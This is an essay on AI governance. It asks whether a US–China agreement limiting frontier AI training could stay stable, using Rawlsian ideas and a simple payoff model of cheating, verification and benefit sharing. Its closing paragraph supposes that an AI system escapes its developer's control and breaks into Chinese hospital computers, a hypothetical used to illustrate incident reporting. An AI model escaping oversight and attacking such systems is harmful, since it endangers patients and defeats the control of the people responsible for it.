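Aarne and Petrie estimate the danger using a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They assume the risk would be higher without international coordination. But a country's decision depends on what its leaders believe, and Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good".

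Leaders might also become less afraid because the agreement was working. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers have made AI safe enough to develop. As the research progresses, a secret project becomes safer too. Suppose *W* is 2 and a country has a 75% chance of winning if it breaks the agreement. When the chance of catastrophe is 40%, a breach is worth 0.9 and the country complies. When research has reduced the chance to 20%, a breach is worth 1.2 and the country breaks the agreement. Finke would gradually raise the limit for everyone as the danger fell, so each country would have less to gain by going ahead alone.

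Cheating is also likely to become easier to hide. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in just over four years. Their plan requires no approval or monitoring for models below 10²². They therefore want to ban research that would lead to more capable general-purpose systems. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so inspectors could interview them and governments could protect whistleblowers. But a new idea would still be much harder to detect than a large data centre.

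The design of the agreement affects what a country could gain by cheating. If states use the secure processors only for verification, everyone can start racing soon after a breach, which limits the cheater's lead but makes the race sudden and dangerous. If the processors block forbidden computations, no country can leave the agreement overnight, but one that secretly found a way around the block could train freely while its rivals' chips remained locked. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable. They would change their minds if a cheater could gain a decisive advantage before anyone had time to respond, perhaps within hours, which they thought implausible in 2025.

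### Would a sense of justice be strong enough?

Lasting advantage makes principled motives more necessary, because a country that expects to win has no reason to fear retaliation, but it also makes them less reliable. Suppose *W* is 2, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and a country that breaks the agreement has a 75% chance of winning. A breach is worth 1.35 to it, while compliance is worth 1. To prevent the breach, shame or guilt would have to reduce its value by at least 0.35, more than a third of what compliance is worth. In the valley, a much smaller penalty was enough. A government that weighs fairness against its other aims will therefore often cheat, unlike one that gives fairness the priority Rawls's just citizen gives to justice.

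Even a government with a strong conscience would need assurance that its rival will comply. Suppose guilt would lower its payoff by 0.5, so that it prefers to comply as long as its rival does. If the rival breaks the agreement first, the government can expect only 0.45, whereas it could expect 0.9 if both had raced from the start. It will comply only if it thinks the rival is at least 75% likely to comply. If it puts that likelihood at 70%, it will break the agreement even though it thinks the agreement is fair.

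High stakes also make cheating easier to justify morally. An official may believe that a rival's victory would mean tyranny everywhere, and conclude that she owes more to the rest of the world than to the rival. Scher and colleagues mention that Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation but builds it partly because he thinks others would build it without him. A government that sees its rival as an outlaw state could defend a secret AI project with Rawls's argument for nuclear deterrence.

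Principled motives may be more useful among the people who would carry out the cheating. A forbidden project would need many chips and skilled researchers. If some of these researchers thought the agreement was fair and reported the project, the other side could respond sooner, and the cheat would be less likely to win. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes offering such people protection and asylum. These measures would help most against countries where employees can speak to foreigners or leave without much danger. The government of a more open country might therefore think its own cheating would be easier to catch than its rival's, and trust the agreement less.

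### AI as a national race

A country that sees AI as a contest for rank may reject a limit that would make the country safer. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that Americans had invented superintelligence, that the United States was proud to lead the world in it, and that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". In July, Xi had said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

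Bessent gave a different reason for wanting to stay ahead. He said an American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Inspection could partly ease this fear by showing what Chinese companies were building, but it would not satisfy someone who simply wants the United States to be first.

Pride can also support an agreement. Bessent spoke of reconciling competition with "the responsibilities of leadership", and a president could present restraint as something a leading country owes the world. The pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions does not rank either country below the other. But a limit that let American companies keep their best models and stopped China from training equally good ones would openly rank China below the United States, as the Washington Naval Treaty did Japan. Chinese officials might reject it even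 if they feared AI as much as Americans did.

Good relations between leaders can't replace acceptance by their successors. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes Trump as telling Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The halt that Scher and colleagues want would have to last much longer than the two leaders' time in charge.

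Voters may be more willing to accept limits than their leaders. Finke cites polls that suggest public support in the United States and Britain but finds little data from most other countries, so it is impossible to say whether the American and Chinese publics would both support a mutual limit. Even in the countries with polls, people who support slowing AI down may not be willing to keep an agreement if, for example, a newspaper reports that China is cheating. A more useful survey would ask people in several countries whether they would keep a limit if inspectors might miss some violations, and whether their answer depended on which country was ahead.

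Expert opinion is somewhat easier to observe. Leading AI researchers and executives from both the United States and China signed a 2023 statement that compares the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Finke also reports that the chief executives of the AI companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured slower development but doubted an international agreement was feasible. If they meant it, they face an assurance problem. But a company that hopes to win the race has reason to say the same thing, and Finke cautiously writes that developers "wish, or claim to wish," to slow down.

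### Who would gain from a limit

If a limit prevented a catastrophe, everyone would benefit, including people in countries that had refused to sign. The burdens would be much less equal. Under the plan of Scher and colleagues, people could still use existing AI systems, but nobody could train a new one above the threshold. American companies would keep some of the best models, and other countries would lose the chance to overtake them by building bigger ones.

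Scher and colleagues nonetheless list the loss of the American lead among the plan's drawbacks, presumably because the United States would give up the chance to extend it. Each country could therefore complain that the agreement favoured the other. China could point to the lead that existing American systems have over its own, and the United States could point to what it would have built without the agreement.

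Aarne and Petrie describe two promises that could reassure a country that is behind in AI. A "sovereignty guarantee" would let the leading country go on improving its AI as long as it did not threaten other countries' security, for example by developing defences that made their nuclear weapons useless. A "balance of power guarantee" would stop any country from getting too far ahead, perhaps by capping compute or requiring countries to share their best models.

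The leading country would much prefer to give a sovereignty guarantee, because it could keep most of the benefits of its lead. A lagging country has good reason to refuse, because nobody can list in advance every invention that might threaten it. By the time a new one appeared, the country might be too weak to insist on anything. A sovereignty guarantee fits Rawls's tolerance of unequal wealth among peoples if the leading country can be trusted to keep its promise, but the difference in power would make that promise easier to break.

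The leader may also refuse an equal agreement. In the model with *W* at 1.5 and a 10% chance of catastrophe, a country with an 80% chance of winning can expect 1.08 from a race and only 1 from equal terms. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the lagging country could offer concessions. Giving up 0.08 would leave it with 0.92, far more than the 0.27 it could expect from racing.

But suppose the countries later change places. The country that made the concession now has an 80% chance of winning, so a breach is worth 1.08 to it and compliance only 0.92. The concession that persuaded the other country to sign now gives this one a stronger reason to leave. The countries could renegotiate and give the extra share to whichever was ahead, but the terms would then change with the balance of power, as in Rawls's modus vivendi. If both put the chance of catastrophe above one in six, neither would need a concession,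 and an equal agreement would hold whichever country led.

Poorer countries have no realistic chance of winning the race, but they could lose a great deal from delay. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a country that cares only about its expected standard of living will prefer no limit when it expects unrestricted AI to raise that standard by more than about 11%. A country with few doctors and teachers might hope for a much larger gain. This calculation overstates the case against a limit, because it treats a delay as permanent and ignores the future generations that extinction would prevent. But it helps explain why a government that fears AI could vote against an agreement to restrict it.

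Such a government would also have little say in the rules. Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge of an executive council that could later admit other powerful states. They argue that a small council can respond quickly to new dangers. But a country that shares the burden could reasonably ask for the equal standing that developing countries received in the Montreal Protocol's fund. Trager and colleagues would at least give countries without frontier AI seats on their organisation's board.

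### Sharing the benefits

Most plans offer poorer countries something in return. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes letting members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial purposes and having wealthier members give poorer ones technical assistance and help with costs. Trager and colleagues want an international body to share safe AI technology and to monitor companies on behalf of countries that want this. Aarne and Petrie think a secure processor could let one country run another's model privately without being able to copy it.

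People offer to share benefits for different reasons. The MIRI team presents access to computing mainly as an incentive for countries to join. Xi appealed to justice when he offered to help developing countries, warning that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices". He also proposed an open-source AI community for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. This would give poorer countries an alternative to expensive Western systems, but it would also give China more influence over the systems they use. If China took the lead in AI and then stopped releasing its best models, that would suggest it had shared them mainly to catch up.

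The leading country may object that it is giving away an advantage it invested in. Aarne and Petrie accept that this is a lot to ask of a country that expects to benefit from being ahead. Sharing also conflicts with safety. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, no inspector can recall it, so open-source sharing could weaken the limit it was meant to make acceptable.

Access through monitored clusters avoids this problem but makes poorer countries dependent. If a country's hospitals run on the coalition's computers, a quarrel with the United States or China could leave them without software. The country's membership would then be non-voluntary in Walton's sense, because it could not reasonably leave. Aarne and Petrie consider sharing models in a way that the provider could not reverse. This would protect the recipient, but the coalition could no longer punish a breach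 by withdrawing access.

### Could moral learning work in time?

Writers on AI have borrowed Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, mostly to ask what people with different outlooks could agree on. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues that it would help to design AI according to principles with this kind of support worldwide. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) finds such a consensus in basic protections that many cultures recognise. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) compares the idea with "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. No published work seems to apply Rawls's stability requirement to AI agreements, so its implications for them have to be inferred from his theory.

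To meet Rawls's stability requirement, the United States and China would each have to keep the limits because it had come to think them fair, even when it expected to win by breaking them. Moral learning takes time, and religious toleration took generations to gain this kind of acceptance. An agreement on AI might face its hardest test within a few years, when one country discovered a better way to train models or overtook the other.

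The countries also have to see each other comply when they could have cheated. Chips that block forbidden training would make an agreement safer at first, but they would give each country little evidence of what the other would do without them. Verification leaves countries free to cheat, so each learns more from the other's compliance. This is a reason to move gradually from enforcement by chips to verification as trust grows, if the early years go well.

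Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and adding limits later. The new channel for reporting AI incidents could help build that confidence. Suppose an American company lost control of an AI system that then broke into Chinese hospital computers, and the US government told China before Chinese investigators had traced the attack. The US would embarrass itself and give up the chance to deny responsibility, so China would have some reason to believe its next report. If both governments reported only incidents the other had already discovered, neither would learn much about whether it could trust the other to keep to a limit.
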